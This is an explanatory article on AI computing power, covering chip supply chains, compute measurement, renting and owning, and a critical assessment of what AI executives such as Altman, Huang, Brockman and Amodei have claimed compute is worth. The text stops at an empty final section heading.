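# What AI leaders say computing power is worth, and whether scarce compute gives AI developers a competitive advantage

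## What AI compute is and how it is bought, used and measured

Compute, in the AI industry, is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, to run them and to experiment on them. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. It is also the largest cost of the business: Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, and much of what outsiders know about compute rests on its estimates.)

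Executives of AI companies have called compute a future currency, the source of their revenue and what will decide which company wins. Such statements tend to mix three questions that need separate answers: whether compute is scarce, whether it is what limits AI progress, and whether a developer with more of it gains a lasting lead.

### What compute consists of

An AI chip performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's chips are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold but over 66% of the computing capacity in use, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity.

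High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor in the same package, feeds it data at great speed, and is the most expensive component of the chip. Processors sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. A large model runs on many chips that must keep exchanging results, so builders pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. A whole site contains many such racks. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, will need $32 billion of construction and equipment, and about as much electricity as Seattle.

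### From chip design to data centre

A cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer to design, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy think tank IAPS. Most designers own no factories, so they send the finished layout to a fabrication plant, or fab. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the fabs that make nearly all leading AI chips. Machines there coat a disc of silicon (a wafer) with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a stencil, and etch the resulting pattern into the material underneath. They repeat this for each layer, through hundreds of steps. Workers and machines then cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them with memory.

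All of that applies to a fab that already exists. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to volume production. A fab that TSMC decided to build at the time of the call would therefore reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

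TSMC's suppliers can't expand any faster. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. In a 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says ASML can make about 70 of the machines a year and will reach only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with aggressive expansion. He calculates that one gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's newest chips takes about 2 million passes through these machines, roughly a year's work for three and a half of them. Memory supply is also slow to expand. SK Hynix, one of the three main memory makers, has a $13 billion plant coming that won't start up until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. The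 company has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Data centres are faster to build. Patel says construction takes less than a year, and eight months for Amazon's quickest. Epoch AI puts it at about two years for Abilene, a very large site. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building, and Patel says part of Google's current capital spending is deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. The last step is installation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months in early 2025 to get delivered hardware earning money, and a few weeks by the end of that year.

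Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and informed people disagree about which one that is. In January 2026, TSMC's management told analysts that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's own wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Epoch AI thought memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Patel expects ASML's machines to be the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. All three are in chip manufacture, where the delays are longest, so the compute developers have today depends largely on what suppliers decided to build several years ago.

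### Training, experiments and inference

A developer divides its compute among three uses. One is training, which produces a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts each next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code. Each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the compute in this stage goes to generating the attempts.

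Before training a model for release, researchers run experiments. They try ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that nobody outside the company sees. Inference is running a finished model for its users. A developer can shift many of its chips from one use to another, so a surge of customers can reduce the compute available for the next model.

Within research and development, experiments use far more compute than the final training of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They compared the estimated cost of training the companies' released models with the research compute spending in their IPO filings. Final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, the figure was 9.6%, or about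 $500 million out of $5 billion.

The MiniMax number is uncertain because it depends heavily on a single video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share drops to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a big final run, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Even so, a famous model's training compute is a poor guide to how much its developer spent developing it.

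### The scaling law in words

Developers keep buying compute because of a regularity called a scaling law. As training compute grows, along with the size of the model and the amount of data, the model's error in predicting text falls smoothly and fairly predictably. But each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by less than the one before. If, to use invented numbers, each tenfold increase removed a tenth of the remaining error, raising compute from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 would lower the error from 100 to 90 to 81 to about 73. Steady progress by this route therefore requires exponentially growing inputs, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes the recent history of AI in similar terms. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

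The law describes what happens when methods stay the same. Developers also look for better methods and data, which let a model reach the same error with less compute. Lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into usefulness. A small drop may give the model a skill that customers will pay for, or make no difference that they notice.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. The total number that went into a model is its training compute; Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5 × 10^26, which would keep a 2024 iPad Pro busy for about 400,000 years. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations per second that a chip can perform. Denain and Wu get from operations to money like this:

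$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For pretraining, they assume a utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35 and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on the chip they assume, the formula gives a cost of about $120 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price. At the lowest utilisation and highest price, the cost is about $560 million, so two companies could report the same training compute and have very different bills.

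H100-equivalents measure a stock of chips. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing theoretical peak speeds. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, on an index that includes both, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

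Companies often describe their compute in gigawatts, the electrical power of their data centres. The unit is convenient for them because it doesn't show which chips a company uses, but that also makes it an imprecise measure of compute. Nvidia's B200 chip does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, so a company with half a gigawatt of B200s would have about one and a half times the compute of a rival with a full gigawatt of A100s. Gigawatt figures can also refer to different things, and some include capacity that has not been built yet. According to Epoch AI, the power of a whole site, including cooling, is 20% to 50% higher than that of the computers inside, and average consumption is only 60% to 80% of capacity.

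Dollars spent are an imperfect measure of computing power because prices depend on the seller. Epoch AI found that a dollar buys more computation with some custom chips, including Google's, than with Nvidia's, because Nvidia earns a high margin. Timing also distorts comparisons between spending and capacity, since annual spending covers the whole year, while capacity is usually reported as of the last day.

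The gap between two AI developers can look quite different depending on how their compute is measured. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic at around 70% of its rival OpenAI's level at the end of 2025, measured by power. That figure is a competitor's estimate, taken from an internal OpenAI memo. Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic's spending rose steeply towards December, which would explain some of the difference between the two figures. Anthropic also relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, and their lower price could explain some of it too.

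### Owning and renting

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $50 billion to build and about $10 billion a year to rent. Epoch AI (2025) gave a lower building cost, about $29 billion per gigawatt of total site power; newer, more expensive chips may explain part of the difference. The companies that can afford to build are mostly hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and a few other giants like Meta. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, build capacity to rent out.

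According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. MiniMax and Z.ai also rent most of theirs. Developers seldom pay by the hour. Patel says, for example, that the vast majority of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts. Some cloud companies also run a developer's model on their own chips, sell access to it and share the revenue with the developer. Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute would raise the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly a quarter each.

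Google and Meta mostly own their chips, but their AI laboratories do not get all of them. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs a large share of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A ranking of companies by the compute they own is therefore very different from a ranking of laboratories by the compute they can use. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, builds capacity for its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

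### Scarcity, binding constraints and competitive advantage

Compute is scarce when buyers want more of it than they can get at the going price, or when that price is well above the cost of supplying it. It is a binding constraint on a developer if adding compute alone would raise output more directly than adding any other input. A competitive advantage is a lead in model quality, cost or profit that rivals cannot remove by buying the same input on the same terms.

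If five laboratories each want 200,000 chips in a year when the makers can deliver only 100,000 to each, chips are scarce. They are also the binding constraint if every laboratory has promising experiments waiting for chips. Yet no laboratory has an advantage, because all five face the same shortage. If one of them then lost its best researchers, chips would be just as scarce, but another 50,000 would do little for that laboratory because the loss of researchers would be holding it back.

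Conversely, compute can be the main limit on a developer's results even when it isn't scarce. In a slack market, a university group could rent any number of chips at a price close to cost, but if its grant covers only eight, more chips would improve its results faster than anything else. And a company with a better, secret training method would lead its rivals even if chips were plentiful.

A real case from the spring of 2026 resembles that of the laboratory that lost its researchers. xAI had built two of the world's largest data centres in record time, and it agreed to rent all of the first, Colossus 1, and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, takes this as a sign that xAI, which was losing key staff, could not make use of the site. Alternatively, xAI may have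 earned more by renting it out. Either way, the deal shows that a developer could hold a great deal of compute during a shortage and still not have a leading model.

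## What AI executives say computing power is worth

AI executives have called compute a currency, a source of revenue, the key to winning and the basis of a new kind of economy. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Compute as a currency or a commodity

The best-known statement comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In March 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" and "maybe the most precious commodity in the world". His reasoning was about demand more than money. Perhaps 6 billion people buy a smartphone every two years, he said, so the world needs about 3 billion phone chips a year, and making 30 billion would not sell ten times as many phones. He compared compute to energy, because the amount people use depends on the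 price. He would have an AI read his email all day if compute were cheap, but might use it only for trying to cure cancer if it were expensive.

Economists call this elastic demand: when the price falls, the amount people buy rises by a larger percentage, so total spending goes up. OpenAI has since run something close to a test of this. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar writes that the company cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026. Developers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. At a fifth of the old price, Luna brings in more money only if customers use more than five times as many tokens. A before-and-after comparison would overstate the evidence for Altman's theory, because AI use was already growing quickly. A better test would compare Luna with Terra, a more expensive model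 whose price fell by only 20% on the same day.

Altman took the comparison with money further on the All-In podcast in May 2024. He suggested that "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly calls one GPU for every person "a good baseline" in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. However, he expects the industry to build tens of millions of GPUs, nowhere near billions.

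To work as money, a thing has to keep its value, serve as a common measure for prices and be acceptable as payment.

Compute does not hold its value well. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. Altman relied on this point when he said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in autumn 2026 that it was "quite terrible" for scarce memory to sit in people's own computers, in use 5% of the time, when a data centre could keep it in use (The Indian Express, *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*). A company can store the chips themselves, but they lose value as better ones arrive. The newsletter defaultstate (2026) puts their useful life at about 36 months and says that the cost of inference falls roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 in compute today would cost $25 next year and about $6 the year after.

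During a shortage, the price of compute can rise for a while. According to defaultstate, the cost of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 an hour in mid-February 2026 to $4.08 in mid-April, which benefited chip owners. But this doesn't make compute a currency, since used cars also rise in price when car factories fall behind. People who hold a currency normally want it to keep its value, while Altman seems to want compute to become much cheaper. *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026), a Russian summary of his Cheeky Pint interview, reports that he put the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity and running it for five years at $70 billion, and said that $20 billion, about 70% less, would be far more attractive. He hopes AI-controlled robots will bring the cost down to that level by making chips, turbines and solar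 panels and then building the data centres.

Prices are also awkward to state in compute because, unlike dollars, units of compute differ in value. An hour on one chip can be worth far more than an hour on another, and tokens vary as much. After the July price cut, OpenAI charged $1.20 for a million output tokens from Luna and $12 for a million from Terra.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, often called its systems "fungible". The word ordinarily means that any unit can replace any other, but he seems to have meant that the systems are versatile. In his speech at Nvidia's March 2026 conference, described in RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and the new token economics* (2026), he applied it to hardware that can run models for language, biology, graphics and robotics. In August, Nvidia (2026) told investors that its compute is "productive, fungible, rentable, and durable", and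 that this limits the risk of backing AI laboratories because other customers could take over the hardware. That is a sensible point about versatility, and it will matter to lenders. But versatility does not make an hour of computing a standard unit, just as an hour of lorry time is not one even though many firms could use a lorry for many cargoes.

Traders have found a partial solution to the problem. In May 2026 two of the largest exchange operators, CME Group and the Intercontinental Exchange, announced futures on compute, which let buyers and sellers fix a price in advance. The contracts are based on published indices of GPU rental rates, and each index has to specify the chip, much as an oil contract specifies a grade of crude. CME's chairman called compute "the new oil of the 21st century". defaultstate is enthusiastic about the idea but doubts that a market with essentially one producer,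 Nvidia, counts as a commodity market. That overstates Nvidia's position, since Google and Amazon have their own chips, but Nvidia's chips provide about two thirds of AI computing capacity, which gives it far more influence on price than a commodity producer normally has.

### Compute exchanged for shares

Compute has most resembled money when used as payment. Defaultstate reports that in May 2026, Altman offered each of 169 startups in the accelerator Y Combinator $2 million worth of OpenAI tokens in return for equity. The offer used an uncapped SAFE, a standard contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells stock at a set price. If a startup then raised money at a valuation of $40 million, OpenAI's $2 million would become about 5% of the company. If all 169 had accepted, OpenAI would have paid $338 million in tokens.

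The terms seem to support a weaker claim than the newsletter's conclusion that compute has become a substitute for cash. The contract states the amount in dollars, but the tokens buy inference from OpenAI, so a startup can't pay its staff with them. The deal is more like a landlord taking a stake in a shop instead of rent, which works because the shop needs premises anyway.

OpenAI's side of the deal is harder to value. The $2 million is presumably the retail price, and serving the tokens may cost OpenAI much less. defaultstate adds that falling inference costs will have made the tokens cheaper still by the time the shares arrive. But any tokens the startup uses before then cost OpenAI whatever inference costs at the time. While capacity is short, OpenAI also can't sell those tokens to anyone else.

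Larger companies had already made similar exchanges. Amazon and Google secured stakes in startups such as Anthropic by supplying most of the cloud computing and chips they needed, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth*. Lenders also accept compute as collateral, as they do houses and aircraft. CoreWeave raised roughly $28 billion in debt and equity in a year, partly by borrowing against its chips and customer contracts. Compute is therefore a valuable asset with an increasingly organised market, and Altman's comparison with energy describes it better than his comparison with currency. By March 2026 he was using the energy comparison again, predicting at a BlackRock infrastructure conference that people would buy AI by the meter, like electricity or water, according to ITC.ua's *ИИ будут включать в коммунальные услуги,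 как газ и воду* (2026).

### Compute as revenue

Altman wrote that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue" in a September 2025 blog post connected with Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. The longer extract in Republic World's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Unveils 'Gigawatt-a-Week' AI Factory Plan* shows that the sentence was about how OpenAI would finance its data centres, so he was in effect giving investors a reason to expect their money back.

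Huang went further on 25 February 2026, in Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). An analyst pointed out that the big cloud companies' capital spending was close to $700 billion for the year, that their cash flow was under pressure, and that investors doubted they could spend even more the next year. Huang replied that he was confident in their cash flow because "compute equals revenues". He argued that a company needs compute to generate tokens and tokens to increase its revenue.

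The argument establishes that nobody can earn money from AI without compute. It does not establish that more compute brings in more money. A restaurant needs a kitchen, but a second kitchen doubles its takings only if enough people are queuing outside. For a company that sells AI by the token, the full relation is:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{capacity} \times \text{tokens per unit of capacity} \times \text{share of tokens sold} \times \text{price per token}$$

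Capacity here means the compute that serves customers, excluding research. Revenue rises in proportion to capacity only if the other three terms stay constant, and they vary a lot. Huang stressed tokens per unit of capacity. He told the analysts that because every data centre has limited power, the chips that produce the most tokens per watt earn the most revenue per gigawatt. This argument supports buying Nvidia's newest hardware as much as it supports buying more compute.

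It also means that revenue can grow while capacity stays the same. In an example from Friar's July 2026 post, OpenAI's engineers, with help from its model GPT-5.6 Sol, cut the cost of serving customers by 20%, so the same budget could serve 25% more. Price can have the opposite effect, as with Luna.

By August 2026 Huang had shortened the slogan to "compute is revenue", in a press release from Nvidia (2026). The company made a stronger claim in its prepared remarks for that day's earnings call, saying that the leading AI laboratories' growth "isn't limited by their technology or customer demand; it's limited by compute". Nvidia's explanation for this limit was largely financial. It said the laboratories are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support, and lack the investment-grade financing needed to secure data centres on their own. If lenders' caution is holding a laboratory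 back, a larger supply of chips won't help until it can borrow the money to use them. Nvidia also expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least early 2028, so laboratories may well be limited by both financing and supply.

In a speech in Berlin on 21 October 2026, Huang said that a data centre that earns $40 billion a year loses about $10 billion of revenue if it opens three months late, according to the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报 in *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026). He also introduced a system of prefabricated modules that, according to Nvidia, can cut installation on a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. His estimate holds only if paying customers are waiting on the first day. He also counts postponed revenue as lost, which is only partly right, because the data centre can still earn the money later, though by then its chips will be older and some customers may have gone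 elsewhere. Three weeks after the speech, Huang resigned and finance chief Colette Kress became interim chief executive, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports.

Testing the claim would require knowing how much revenue different developers earn per gigawatt, whether that figure is stable, and how much capacity goes unsold. Companies order more compute when they expect more sales, so it is not enough to show that compute and revenue grow together, as they do in figures Friar has published for OpenAI. The best evidence would come from cases where capacity changed for a reason unrelated to expected sales, such as a storm that delayed construction. If compute equals revenue, sales after such a delay should fall short of plan by about the same percentage as capacity.

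### Compute as the source of economic growth

Brockman makes the broader claim that the world is moving towards a "compute-powered economy". The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output of large ones* summarises an essay in which he argues that what a computer can do for someone depends mainly on how much computing power is available. Small teams could then do work that once took much larger ones. He used the phrase "compute-powered economy" again in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that bringing this economy about is part of what OpenAI's corporate structure has to support. As a prediction about GDP, this would mean that output grows fastest where people have the most compute.

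Compute can raise GDP in two ways. Building a data centre counts towards GDP as investment, even if no one puts it to good use. Using the data centre may also make workers more productive, which is the effect Brockman has in mind. *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy* (Takahashi, 2026) reports claims about the industry's economic contribution, but such claims are relevant to Brockman's thesis only if they separate productivity gains from investment.

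A firm in Germany can rent chips in Texas, so the amount of compute inside a country's borders may differ greatly from the amount its firms use. Executives who talk about national competition usually mean the compute inside a country's borders. In his September 2025 post, Altman warned that other countries were building chip plants and energy supply "much faster" than the United States. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that electricity generation was the main limit on scaling AI, and that China might overtake the United States in total AI compute because it builds energy infrastructure faster. Even if both are right about construction, the country with more data centres would not necessarily become richer.

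A good test of whether AI compute raises output per worker would be to see if output rose more at firms that got large amounts of compute early than at similar firms that got it later. Comparing countries would prove little, because rich countries buy more of almost everything. Some of what compute produces also won't show up in economic statistics. A mathematical proof, for example, may be very valuable to science but add almost nothing to measured GDP for years. Altman said on Cheeky Pint that a single mathematical problem had taken about $10 million worth of computing, and that OpenAI's spending on mathematics had reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

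Altman expressed a more ambitious version of the same hope in his September 2025 post, writing that with 10 gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor, and that a shortage would force people to choose between them. He qualified the cancer cure with "maybe", and the post doesn't explain how 10 gigawatts would lead to either result. The passage is better read as a case for building more than as an estimate of what a gigawatt is worth.

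### Compute as what decides the race

In June 2026, Brockman made the claim that matters most for competition. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that he suggested at the outlet's AI summit that the laboratory with the most compute will win in the end, provided that models keep improving fast and at roughly the same pace across the leading laboratories. The article paraphrases that claim, but quotes Brockman directly as saying that there won't be enough compute in the world to meet demand. OpenAI had promoted its compute to investors in a memo that April.

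That condition changes the meaning of the claim. If laboratories with very different amounts of compute keep producing models of similar quality, compute would determine the winner by letting one company serve customers its rivals have to turn away, not by making its models better. Evidence for this would appear in sales and market share, particularly when a competitor rations access, and much less in benchmark scores. Brockman also doesn't specify what counts as winning, and a company could have the most users and still lose money on them.

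Brockman bases his forecast of lasting scarcity on the gap between the roughly 10 to 20 million people then using AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and ChatGPT's about one billion users. If all of ChatGPT's users took up agents, the number of agent users would grow 50- to 100-fold. If the cost of inference kept falling fourfold a year, though, the same spending would cover a 64-fold increase after three years. But Brockman also expects each person to use far more AI than they do now. His forecast therefore depends on whether demand for AI grows faster than its cost falls, and he offers no figures for that.

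Brockman's claims about OpenAI's own position are better supported. He told Key Context that the company had been short of compute for many years, that people's productivity on every team depended directly on how much they got, and that the most intense arguments inside the company were over how to allocate it. In an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said OpenAI would not have enough even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out hard tasks. OpenAI had just given up video generation to free resources, which is better evidence that compute was limiting it than any forecast. This doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead, since its rivals could be just as short of compute.

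The two finance chiefs spoke in the same week of May 2026 (Observer, 2026). Friar called compute a "huge competitive advantage" at a time when "there's not a lot of compute in 2026". Krishna Rao of Anthropic called it "the lifeblood of our business" and said he spent 30% to 40% of his time on decisions about it. Rao's is the weaker claim about competitive advantage, because Anthropic's rivals depend on compute just as much. Unlike the other executives quoted here, he also warned that a company can overspend by ordering too much compute or leave customers unserved by ordering too little.

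Friar's claim depends on an advantage that competitors can't copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both buy from Nvidia and Amazon, and either can sign a contract with a new supplier. But a developer that foresaw demand and reserved capacity two years before a rival has a lead the rival can't copy, though it should shrink as the rival's own orders arrive. One could test this by checking whether a developer that secured more capacity gained customers during a shortage and kept them once the shortage eased.

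Friar was more guarded by the end of July. She wrote that "the objective is not to build the most infrastructure" and that OpenAI should deploy the right capacity at the right time, to meet credible demand. Altman's stated aim would weaken the advantage further. In March, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he said that decisions about how to ration compute almost always go badly and that the best course was "to just flood the market". If the industry managed that, any developer with the money could buy as much compute as it wanted, and a head start in reserving chips would be worth very little.

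## Executives who disagree, and what each speaker stands to gain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become enormously valuable within a few years, but thinks a company could ruin itself by buying compute too early. Other leaders object that new ideas or electricity are scarcer than chips, or that much of the promised capacity will never be built.

### Amodei on buying too early

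On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if AI might amount to a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would earn money. A model might invent a drug, but people would still have to test, approve and manufacture it. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after the technology, or conceivably five. Data centres take so long to build that a developer has to commit to buying compute before it knows when the revenue will arrive.

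Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in run-rate revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, enough to cover an order for $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting then. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, which is $750 billion less than the annual compute bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion and the gap $900 billion. Amodei said that with such an order, Anthropic would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion.

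The example is harsh because the plan spends every dollar of forecast revenue on compute. He also gave a milder one, again with invented numbers. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the profit, ignoring other costs, is $50 billion. Each dollar of inference compute therefore supports $3 of revenue. If customers want to buy $D$ billion worth of AI, then:

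$$\text{profit} = D - 100 \qquad \text{research compute} = 100 - \frac{D}{3}$$

| What happens to demand | Revenue ($bn) | Profit ($bn) | Compute left for research ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above forecast | 240 | 140 | 20 |
| As forecast | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Grows fivefold, not tenfold | 75 | −25 | 75 |
| Tenfold growth comes a year late | 15 | −85 | 95 |

This developer can miss its forecast by a third before it loses money. Amodei had made the same point at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, saying that a company's margins determine how large an error it can survive. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he did not know then whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, and wanted to buy an amount of compute the company could afford even in a bad case. He added that some players were "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks.

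In the last row of the table, the developer loses $85 billion but has nearly twice the planned research compute. If it can survive the loss, it may train a better model than a cautious rival. Patel argued that a company buying $300 billion of compute a year would suffer if a competitor bought $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there was "some gain", but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also expects diminishing returns. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion budget would buy only 1.4 times as much research compute, and the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying engineers.

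The argument assumes that a developer is stuck with compute it doesn't need, but it can sublet, as xAI did with Colossus 1. Some startups have also resold capacity after the demand they predicted didn't appear, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Subletting or reselling works when one company has misjudged its own customers' demand. But Amodei's main worry is that the whole economy will adopt AI slowly, in which case every developer would have spare capacity at once and rents would fall.

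OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion. In April 2026, when demand had already outgrown Anthropic's capacity, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". It claimed that Anthropic was on "a meaningfully smaller curve", as Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The two companies disagree less about the value of compute than about how much risk to take for it. Amodei told the DealBook audience that he thought scaling would lead to human-level AI.

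### Sutskever on ideas

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and later co-founded a much smaller laboratory, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on getting better models by adding compute and data to a known recipe. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, but it led them all to do the same thing, and he thinks there are now more companies than ideas. He said that pretraining data will run out, and he doesn't believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

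Sutskever's evidence is historical. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, used two GPUs. No experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimates equal about two of today's. These cases show that a small laboratory can find a very important idea, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell which of its ideas is important. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. The examples are also successes chosen in hindsight, so they leave out the compute researchers spent on ideas that failed.

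Sutskever accepts that more compute helps a company build the very best system, and that compute becomes "one of the big differentiators" when everyone works within the same paradigm. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His position is closer to Greg Brockman's than it first appears. Brockman predicts that the laboratory with the most compute will win, on the assumption that the leading laboratories improve at about the same pace. Sutskever expects someone to find a different approach, in which case that assumption would fail.

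### Power shortages and cancelled projects

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that his problem was "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". According to Tom's Hardware, the interviewer had asked about Jensen Huang's claim that there would be no glut of compute for two or three years. Nadella agreed that a glut wasn't the problem, but said Microsoft couldn't build fast enough near a power supply. He also said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for the chips, according to a collection of executives' remarks compiled by the investor Tunguz.

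Sam Altman gave a similar answer that October in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. When asked what one thing would give the world more compute, he said "Electrons" and named natural gas as the short-term solution. Eight months earlier, he had said OpenAI was out of GPUs.

A power shortage can make compute as scarce as a chip shortage does, but it may benefit different companies. Any developer with the money can join the queue for chips, but only one can occupy a particular site with a grid connection. If power is the tighter limit, a company that secured good sites early could keep its lead for years. But by January 2026, TSMC was telling analysts that wafers were the main bottleneck, so Nadella's problem may have been specific to Microsoft or to that moment.

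Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, doubts companies' announcements of new computing capacity. He told the Hindustan Times story's reporters that companies had announced many projects and then cancelled them, or built "significantly less" than they had promised. The head of Arcee, another small developer, described a deal for capital and computing capacity that collapsed because the partner's data centre was late. Neither man estimated how much announced capacity is never built. Nvidia and OpenAI's plans are much better documented and give some idea of how much a plan can shrink after it is announced.

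### When a supplier finances its customer

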